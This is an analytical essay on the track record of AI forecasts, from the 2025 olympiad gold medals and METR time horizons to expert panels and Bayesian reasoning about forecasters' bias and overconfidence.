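The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for high-school students. They get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day, and can score up to 42 points. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal.

The tournament's participants forecast the year in which an AI would win gold, rather than a probability for 2025. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that on such questions they gave the years by which they thought the chance would be 5%, 50% and 95%. To get a probability for 2025, you have to fill in the curve between and beyond those points, and for an early date the result depends heavily on the method.

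Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the end of 2022 a forecaster puts a 5% chance on gold by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2035. If the probability rises in a straight line from zero to 5%, the chance by the end of 2025 is 2.5%. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve through the same two points, the chance is about 0.1%. The estimate for 2025 therefore depends heavily on which curve is assumed. The figures of 2.3% and 8.6% show that both groups thought gold by 2025 was unlikely and that the superforecasters thought it less likely, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

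Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already put probabilities on the medal. They had been arguing about whether AI progress would be smooth or come in sudden jumps, and Christiano expected it to be smoother. They compared forecasts in November 2021, and Christiano wrote up the terms in February 2022. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, that an AI built before the contest could win gold within the time limits at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI could solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, under the same conditions.

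Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but he too had allowed for a probability well below one half. With Yudkowsky at 16% and Christiano at 8%, the medal favours Yudkowsky's view by a likelihood ratio of 2, and Christiano had said in advance that he would concede about that much. Neither company's model solved the sixth and hardest problem in 2025, which is a small point in Christiano's favour. DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved the sixth problem in 2024, but not within the time limit.

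Christiano's post became the basis for Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market where people bet play money. Manifold users reported that Christiano accepted formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line. They noted that DeepMind's systems had solved four of the six problems in 2024, some in minutes and others in up to three days. That was a silver-medal score, one point short of gold. On 12 July 2025, three days before the next olympiad began, the market put the chance of gold at only 45%. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written just before the contest, confirms that no AI system had yet reached a gold-level score.

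| Forecaster | When | Chance of gold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | More than 16% |
| Christiano | November 2021 | Less than 8% |
| Tournament's domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% |
| Manifold | 12 July 2025 | 45% |

The early forecasts were all low. The market's forecast was much higher because its users had by then seen the silver-medal result, but even they thought gold slightly less likely than not. Forecasters in 2022 had to allow for methods that nobody had yet published, whereas by July 2025 the question was mostly whether a company could improve on a known result by a few points.

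The medal result rests partly on what the companies reported. The olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own. Both companies published the solutions, so mathematicians could check the proofs. But the claims that the models worked within the time limit and without human help come from the companies, and the olympiad's organisers said they could not verify how the companies had run the models.

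Whether the medal settles a forecast also depends on the forecast's exact terms. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal in the International Math Olympiad?* (2021) requires an open-source system, and neither model was open source. A late date could therefore have been right for that question but wrong for the capability itself. Yudkowsky had noticed a similar requirement in an existing olympiad challenge for AI, and specified that his 16% was for the technical capability.

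### Where forecasters expected too much

The same tournament participants were too optimistic about climate technology. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. These forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount, proportionally larger errors than any on the AI benchmarks.

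So these people did not underestimate new technology in general. The explanation for their low AI forecasts has to be specific to AI, such as distrust of AI hype or low estimates of AI spending. It would be a mistake to raise all their technology forecasts because they underestimated AI's chances of winning an olympiad gold medal.

The experts did better on AI but not overall. Across the 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate, and that both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it did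 not beat trend extrapolation.

This looks damning, but the Institute points out that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly. An algorithm can do well on rare events without knowing anything. Take ten independent events that each have a 5% chance, one forecaster who correctly says 5% every time, and an algorithm that always says 0%. The chance that none of the events happens is

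0.95¹⁰, or about 60%

In that case the algorithm's penalty under the scoring rule (p − o)² is zero, and the forecaster's is 0.0025 on each question. The algorithm therefore beats a perfectly calibrated forecaster 60% of the time. It does worse if even one of the events happens, and many more questions would be needed to show reliably which is better.

The no-change rule fails on MATH. In August 2021 it would have predicted a score of 6.9% for the following June, which is further from the actual 50.3% than Hypermind's forecast of 12.7%. Continuing the trend would hardly have helped, since published scores had not moved. The simple algorithms are a good default for most quantities, and anyone whose forecast differs from them should have a reason, but they cannot predict a jump in a series that has been flat.

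### Short-range accuracy and long-range risk

The Institute had hoped that short-range results would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. According to Astral Codex Ten, the superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the experts put it at 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

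The tournament gives little support to the argument that superforecasters are probably wrong about extinction because they were wrong about mathematics. The Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero, with none statistically significant. People who had forecast the near future well were not noticeably more or less worried than the others. However, only a few of the resolved questions were about AI, rather than subjects such as hydrogen prices and weapons counts, so a relationship that exists only for AI could easily go undetected.

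One of the questions that resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance and the median AI expert gave it 9%, but only five AI experts answered.

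## One-year forecasts by people who follow AI closely

Many superforecasters in the 2022 tournament missed a mathematics result that had just come out. People who read every model announcement should make that mistake less often, particularly if they forecast only a year ahead. Since late 2024, several groups of them have recorded numerical forecasts, and some of the outcomes are now known.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

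Around the end of 2024, the staff of AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. They recruited most of the 421 participants through their newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, so two rows give a second starting score.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
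|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
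| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The participants differed from typical AI researchers. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Despite these expectations, the group overestimated results on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

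The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because the overall figure combined errors in opposite directions. The median was about 30% too low before o3 and about 10% too high afterwards. The RE-Bench result comes from a single model that attempted five of the seven problems, and a stronger model might have scored higher.

On Cybench, some participants called the tasks hard but didn't extrapolate from past scores. Many also expected AI companies to withhold high scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. Physicists had withheld findings in 1940, but the AI companies published their scores. Participants also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. They were right to doubt that models would invent new threats, but they underestimated how much models could help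 people with little training.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls it naive to conclude from participants' roughly accurate benchmark forecasts that human-level AI is on track for 2030. Participants who expected it later than 2030 forecast the benchmarks equally well. If both groups expected similar scores, the scores are hardly evidence for either group's date.

### Why revenue was harder than test scores

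Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. About 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks did, compared with only 58% of those for revenue. The benchmark figure is less impressive than it looks, because it compares hundreds of ranges with only five results, but participants clearly had more trouble with revenue.

Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey's $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains about two-fifths of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8 times, while many participants had assumed it would grow two to three times.

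The benchmarks came with recent scores, and companies work hard to raise those scores. Revenue also depends on prices and on how many customers find a use for the product. In the poll, each person names only the country's biggest problem, so the result depends on what else worries people. Someone can become much more anxious about AI and still answer "inflation".

The forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, so no single correction would fix forecasts of real-world effects. The split between measured scores and everything else seems to extend beyond this survey. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed Daniel Kokotajlo's well-known essay *What 2026 Looks Like* and found that its technical forecasts held up but most of its political and cultural ones did not. Nardo argues that forecasters got capabilities right by extrapolating straight-line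 trends, which often can't be done for politics. But Kokotajlo is famous partly because his technical forecasts were good, so he is not a typical case.

### Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, although she too expected only about $17 billion in revenue. In January 2026 she published on Planned Obsolescence her forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. For each of five subjects, she chose one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one that she gave about 20%. On 13 August she scored all ten forecasts with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, and explained her judgments in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

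| Subject | Task given about 80% | In August | Task given about 20% | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2, a new card-based video game, as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | Not yet, but on track | Make a film of over ten minutes that she could not easily tell from a festival entry | Not done |
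| Game design | Make a two-hour story game as good as the worst that sell | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as one of the best | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Done in spirit |

If Cotra's odds were right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August it had already managed three of the easier tasks and, on a generous reading, one of the harder ones. She thought AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster on average than she had predicted, though this varied widely by subject. Mathematics was well ahead, games were a little ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track.

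Cotra concluded that AI had not yet planned a wedding from start to finish, because companies have an obvious motive to offer the service and she was sure she would have heard about the first one. She has good coverage, in Goldberg's sense, of an event like that. Fable's answer on birthday parties was that AI had probably organised one that nobody had publicly documented, while Sol's was that it probably had not. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but called the matter unclear, which seems right, because few people would report a successful children's party.

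The prediction about the journal paper was the hardest to score. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified the results. When Cotra said on X that her prediction had failed, several people replied that the agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper. She accepted that this made the result ambiguous, but said she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

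Cotra does not seem to have published another scoring since, but later results support her on the mathematics. In October, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #189* that OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, along with many others. These results do not address the objection about writing, which her original wording also requires.

### A time horizon that kept moving

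Cotra also forecast the time horizon that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, calculates for each model. METR estimates how long software tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In January the longest horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours.

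Within two months Cotra thought 24 hours was much too low. By then, she explained in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very rough because METR had few tasks that long, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks expected to take people more than eight hours. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December if anybody could measure it. She also doubted that the number would mean much by then, because people can split a month's work among several agents, which they can't do with an hour's debugging.

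Changes in METR's methods can move the target too. Two weeks after Cotra's forecast, METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A horizon that doubles every T days grows in a year by a factor of

2^(365/T)

which is 4.6 for the old doubling time and 6.9 for the new one. A year's growth from Opus 4.5's original figure leads to about 22 hours at the old rate. The new tasks also raised that figure by 11%, so at the new rate the same calculation gives about 37 hours. Most of the models were the same, but the extrapolation had moved by 15 hours.

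The same proportional increase in time horizon can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A single growth rate fitted to the whole history includes a period when the horizon could rise quickly without much improvement in the models.

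The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster says he had expected the horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about four times METR's figure, but it turned out to be around twenty times. By contrast, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to show much shorter horizons on the companies' real research tasks. At OpenAI, the horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. As with driverless cars, AI succeeded on chosen tasks well before it worked reliably in ordinary conditions.

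METR revised its tests again on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful.

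### Why Cotra left the extreme odds alone

In January, Cotra gave four extreme outcomes small chances of happening by the end of 2026. She put the near-complete automation of AI research at 10%, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. She gave 5% to a system better than the top human expert in every field, 2.5% to AI that could survive and grow without people, and 0.5% to an irreversible loss of control.

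When AI completed several of the ten tasks early, she did not automatically raise these odds. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. People she respected had also told her in January that her predictions were probably somewhat too bullish. Raising the odds of automated research because of an olympiad score would assume that the two depend on the same abilities. METR's November results suggest that they don't entirely, since designing a useful test is closer to a researcher's job than solving a set problem.

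A METR study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, gave stronger evidence for raising the odds. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI. The estimate surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

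Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The study also found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. A company that progresses twice as fast when its staff work with AI might still progress very slowly without the staff. Full automation by the end of December therefore looks unlikely, but the study is a better reason than the ten tasks to raise the odds for later years.

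### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. The panel consists of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Members of the public also answer many of the same questions.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, almost five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

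One reader pointed out that the set was small, with only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the four best earlier models had solved one each. A model that can solve 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. If ten equally good models tried independently, at least one would do so about 39% of the time. The experts were forecasting the best score by any model, so they should have allowed for one getting lucky. Even so, 14% of 15 is only about two problems, fewer than the three different problems the earlier models had already solved between them.

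In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast METR's horizon at a stricter standard, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

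To get from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, the horizon had to double about once every seven months, close to its average pace from 2019 to 2025. At its more recent pace of doubling every four months, it would reach about 6.4 hours. Trend extrapolation, which the 2022 tournament's participants had failed to beat, produced quite different forecasts depending on the years used. The experts expected a much sharper slowdown after 2026. Their median date for a horizon of 8 hours was 2030, so they expected the horizon to grow by about the same factor in the three or four years after 2026 as in the last eight months of 2026.

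Two longer-range forecasts may also have been too cautious. In an earlier survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting, by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes this summary of the survey but disputes that it reflects the full report. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems equalled or beat the best people on standard forecasting questions by November 2026.

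Bazir reports that the panel also gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or greatly help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. In November, Zvi wrote in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, and that Anthropic had since shortened the proof to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof holds up, something the panel thought unlikely within four years has already happened.

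These results suggest that the panel was too cautious, but it is too soon for forecasts of fast progress to have failed, as it was for Grace's milestones in June 2023.

### What silence means when somebody keeps asking

The institute surveys LEAP's members so often that when a capability is missing from their forecasts, the most likely explanation is that nobody wrote a question about it.

When a panel was never asked about a capability, its silence reflects the question writers' choices more than the experts' views. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the question writers would cover 30% of the capabilities that arrive within a year and 20% of those that do not. A missing question then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.8, which lowers a 20% probability of arrival to 18%. A low forecast from the panel is stronger evidence. If the panel gives less than a 10% chance to 30% of the capabilities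 that arrive and to 90% of those that do not, such a forecast has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and lowers the same 20% to about 8%. But if further results show that the panel gives forecasts that low to 60% of the capabilities that arrive, the ratio rises to 2/3 and the probability falls only to 14%.

Forecasting is easier one year ahead, because the first readable signs of a capability have often appeared by the time the forecast is made. But some of those signs are visible only inside companies. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace rose when it included unreleased models, whose scores outside panellists could not have taken into account. Still, the Cybench forecasts are a reason not to assume that companies will hide whatever is impressive.

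Forecasters can also answer a question about broad consequences without thinking of the capability that causes them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth survey, whose subjects included financial losses from cybercrime. A panellist could estimate those losses carefully without considering whether AI might find a new way to break standard encryption. In early December, American agencies and technology companies issued statements about recent advances in cryptography, and the companies urged a rapid move to stronger methods. Zvi had not yet worked out the details when he wrote *AI #197*, but he warned that AI would gain abilities people had not considered in advance, so nobody should reason from a fixed list of what it will do.

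Anyone who notices a gap in LEAP's questions can suggest a new one through the institute's website.

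## How a record of surprises should change a forecast

When forecasters have missed one AI result after another, the cause of the misses determines whether to expect the next doubtful capability early too. The forecasters may be biased, regularly setting their probabilities too low or their dates too late. They may be unbiased but forecasting a field where progress comes in sudden jumps between long flat stretches. Or one cause, such as a new training method, may have produced the surprises and may produce more.

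If the surprises came from bias, the forecast should shift towards higher probabilities or earlier dates. If they came from uneven progress, the forecast should widen, so that very early and very late arrival both become more likely. If they had a shared cause, only the forecasts of capabilities that depend on that cause should change.

### Shifting, widening and revising

Simon expected a computer chess champion within ten years, and it took almost forty. Coulom expected a Go program that could beat professionals in about ten, and it took less than two. These two errors alone are no reason to make a ten-year forecast shorter or longer, but they are a reason to distrust any forecaster who is 90% sure that a capability will arrive in five to twenty years.

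Suppose the forecaster widens that range to between two and a half and forty years, and keeps the 50% point at ten. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, the chance that the capability arrives within three years rises from 0.2% to about 8%, and the chance that it takes more than thirty years rises from 0.5% to about 10%. People who cite past surprises as a reason to expect a capability soon tend to leave out the increased chance of a long wait.

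Many people's forecast ranges seem too narrow. In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini describes asking his readers for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was what share of the other contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Readers gave a range they were 90% sure of, and anyone with no idea could have answered "0 to 100%". But the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them, so Carlini could tell before knowing the answer that his readers were overconfident. He found the same on every question, and he thinks it applies both to people who expect AGI soon and to people who think language models will never be useful. In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser advises forecasters to keep wide ranges for the dates of inventions and to follow trends in what goes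 into innovation, not just the passage of time.

The surprise arrival of one capability should change the forecast for another when both depend on the same thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new training method has a 30% chance of being a general advance. If it is general, capabilities A and B each have a 50% chance of arriving this year. If it isn't, A has a 5% chance and B has a 7% chance. The forecast for B therefore starts at about 20%. If A arrives, the probability that the method is general rises to 81%, and the forecast for B rises to 42%. A robot that loads dishwashers might have a 20% chance whether or not the method is general, so its forecast should stay at 20%. Cotra reasoned similarly when she declined to raise her odds of automated research just because AI had completed some of her ten tasks early.

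### One surprise, and one surprise in ten

Take a forecaster who gives an event a 2.3% chance, as the superforecasters did with the olympiad gold medal, and suppose that it happens. A reader had a 25% suspicion that this forecaster was biased, so that events given 2.3% actually happen 20% of the time. The only other possibility the reader considers is that the forecaster is calibrated, so that such events happen 2.3% of the time. The likelihood ratio for bias is

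0.20/0.023 = 8.7

This raises the odds of bias from 0.33 to 2.9, and the suspicion from 25% to 74%.

Now suppose that the forecaster had given 2.3% to ten independent events and that only this one happened. The chance of exactly one event in ten is

10 × 0.023 × 0.977⁹ = 18.7%, if the forecaster is calibrated

10 × 0.20 × 0.80⁹ = 26.8%, if the forecaster is biased

The ratio is 1.4, so the suspicion rises only to 32%. Each event that didn't happen has a ratio of 0.80/0.977, or 0.82, and nine of them together cancel most of the evidence from the one event that did happen.

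The reader's probability for the next event that this forecaster puts at 2.3% is the average of 20% and 2.3%, weighted by the probabilities that the forecaster is biased and calibrated, respectively.

| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio for bias | Suspicion of bias | Chance of the next such event |
|---|---|---|---|
| No results yet | None | 25% | 7% |
| One forecast, and the event happened | 8.7 | 74% | 15% |
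| Ten forecasts, no event happened | 0.14 | 4% | 3% |
| Ten forecasts, one event happened | 1.4 | 32% | 8% |
| Ten forecasts, two events happened | 15 | 84% | 17% |

Even a reader who becomes nearly certain of the bias should not put the probability of the next event much above 20%, because such events are still unlikely, though more likely than the forecaster thought.

These results depend on the choice of 20%. If the reader's alternative had been that such events happen 5% of the time, one surprise would have a ratio of only 2.2 and raise the suspicion to 42%. Someone who picks the alternative after seeing the result can get a ratio as high as 43 by supposing that events the forecaster gives a 2.3% chance are certain to happen. It is better to choose the alternative beforehand, based on the size of the errors in the forecaster's earlier record.

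The calculation for ten events also assumes they are independent, but technology forecasts often aren't. Suppose the nine events that didn't happen all needed the same new chip, and the chip was late. They then count as one piece of evidence rather than nine, so the ratio for the whole record is 7.1, and the suspicion rises to 70% instead of 32%.

Dependence can also make a record look worse than it is. If a forecaster gives four independent events a 2.3% chance each and all four happen, the ratio is about 5,700 and the bias is practically certain. If one advance caused all four, they count as a single surprise, with a ratio of 8.7. The AI results in the 2022 tournament were closer to a single surprise.

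### Lists of failed denials

Readers seldom see all ten results. More often they hear about the one forecast that failed. If a writer searches a hundred independent forecasts, each giving an event a 2.3% chance, the writer has a 90% chance of finding at least one event that happened, even when the forecaster is calibrated. When the forecaster is biased, finding one is almost certain. The example therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and should raise a 25% suspicion of bias only to 27%. A reader who mistook it for the forecaster's only prediction would raise that suspicion to 74%.

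Lists of famous mistakes work the same way. Newcomb's article on flight and Rutherford's "moonshine" appear in one collection after another, but hardly anyone collects the denials that proved correct, such as those patent examiners and physics teachers have given for generations to inventors of perpetual motion machines. Twenty failed denials would be alarming if experts had made only forty in all, but if they had made two thousand, they would have been right 99% of the time.

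Carl Sagan made this point about people who defend doubtful beliefs by naming geniuses who were once ridiculed. People laughed at Columbus, at the steamboat builder Robert Fulton and at the Wright brothers, he wrote, "But they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes* gives the source as his book *Broca's Brain*, and Stewart-Williams's *Top 12 Carl Sagan Quotes* includes the preceding sentence, about the believers.

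Sagan's joke shows that ridicule is no sign of genius, but not how much ridicule should count against an idea. Suppose people ridicule 60% of the inventions that later work and 90% of those that never do. Ridicule then has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, which lowers a 20% probability that an invention will work to 14%. Even a complete list of ridiculed successes would help a reader estimate only the 60%, not how often people ridicule ideas that fail.

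One failed denial refutes the claim that experts are never wrong about what is impossible. A list of such errors can also show which reasons tend to fail, such as Newcomb's habit of treating one design as the only design. A reader can then check whether a new denial relies on the same reason.

Sceptics about technology have lists too, such as Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits*, which one reader of *Futurism's Track Record* recommended. That reader summarised it as saying that most predictions fail, whoever makes them, and that they are more often too optimistic than not optimistic enough. But the book is about predictions that went wrong, so it can't show how often predictions go wrong. Another reader warned that choosing past predictions unsystematically turns up those that were right or spectacularly wrong. The remedy is to choose the forecasts before the results are known, as Grace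 did with her 32 milestones.

### Doubters who are almost always right

Even a complete record can mislead if it counts only how often a forecaster was right. *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Alexander, 2022) describes imaginary experts who are right 99.9% of the time and contribute nothing. One is a futurist who answers every claim about a world-changing invention by saying it will change very little. Alexander jokes that a rock carved with "NOTHING EVER CHANGES OR IS INTERESTING" could do the same job.

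Someone who denies every predicted capability is certain to deny a given one whether or not it is coming, so the denial has a likelihood ratio of 1. The denial will usually be correct, because most predicted upheavals don't happen, but it gives a listener no reason to lower the probability that the capability is coming.

In another of Alexander's stories, a volcano has a one in a thousand chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's advisers study the lava, while others secretly consult a rock that says the volcano is not erupting. The queen punishes those who raise false alarms and promotes those who are always calm. After five hundred years only the rock's followers are left, and then the volcano erupts. The queen's mistake is easy to make, because the chance of no eruption in five hundred years is

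0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%

For most of that time, the rock's followers would probably have had a perfect record. Suppose an honest adviser would raise the alarm in 80% of the years with an eruption and 2% of the years without one. The adviser would be right in about 98% of years, compared with 99.9% for the rock. But the adviser's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 40, so it raises the estimated chance of an eruption from 0.1% to almost 4%, while consulting the rock never changes the estimate.

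Alexander's larger worry is false confidence. A person who is 99.9% sure that a new invention won't change everything may consult several experts, hear them all agree, and become 99.999% sure. That increase requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 1/100. If the experts were all applying the same rule the person started with, their agreement added no evidence, and the person should have stayed at 99.9%.

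In *Rock is Strong*, Zvi doubts that real sceptics are right anywhere near 99.9% of the time. A columnist who condemned two strange ideas a week would take about ten years to get through a thousand, and could be wrong about only one of them. Zvi also argues that it takes judgment to decide which ideas deserve instant dismissal. A policy of rejecting everything works for perpetual motion machines but will sometimes be wrong about odd-sounding medical treatments. This is a good objection to treating all doubters as rocks, because a sceptic who can tell the two sorts of claim apart has knowledge, and that sceptic's denials have a ratio below 1.

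Zvi also argues that the futurist would lose badly in a scored contest as soon as one wild prediction came true, but that depends on the scoring rule. Under a rule based on the logarithm of the stated probability, a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens. Under the squared rule, the penalty is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If one event in a thousand happens, someone who said 0% every time gets a total penalty of 1, and someone who correctly said 0.1% every time gets 0.999. With a difference that small, a contest that uses the squared rule could go on for a very long time without revealing that the futurist always says no.

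Zvi puts most of the responsibility for false confidence on the listener, who should notice that the experts' answers follow the rule and discount them. He adds that an expert's unprompted denial may even be evidence for the claim, because somebody evidently thought it needed denying. One reader, a former lifeguard, answered that being right 99.9% of the time can be a terrible record. By his estimate, somebody was drowning about one in every 100,000 times he looked, so a lifeguard who never looked and assumed nobody was drowning would be right 99.999% of the time.

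Neither Alexander nor Zvi gives data on how many real experts behave like the rock. But the argument implies that when a habitual doubter turns out to be wrong about an AI capability, we should stop counting that person's doubts as evidence and start from the probability we would have had without them. The mistake is no reason to expect the next capability that person doubts.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

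Some advances surprise people because they come by a route no forecaster had considered. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, studied the same problem in scientific theories. Scientists often list the possible explanations, rule out all but one and accept the one that remains. This reasoning fails if the true explanation was never on the list. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether anybody could dare to assert that no other hypothesis was imaginable.

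In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford argued from the history of science. As Votsis summarises the argument in a review, scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theories they held. Stanford inferred that today's scientists are missing such theories too. *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025) describes this as an induction from every field and period of past science to the science of the present and future.

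Forecasters argue by elimination when they say that a capability is far off because none of the known methods will produce it. Suppose a forecaster knows of three independent methods and gives each a 5% chance of producing the capability within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 14%. If methods nobody has thought of yet have another 10% chance between them, the total rises to 23%. Language models reached the quicksort milestone in Grace's 2016 survey by one such unforeseen method.

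Critics of Stanford reply that past scientists' particular circumstances explain their failures, according to Sample in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*. If the circumstances have changed, the failures need not continue. For example, nobody foresaw few-shot learning before anyone had trained a language model large enough to show it, but such models now exist. Stanford puts more of the blame on human faculties, which he calls "not well-suited" to exhausting the alternatives (quoted in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*). If he is right, adding researchers would help less, particularly if they all read the same papers and overlook the same possibilities.

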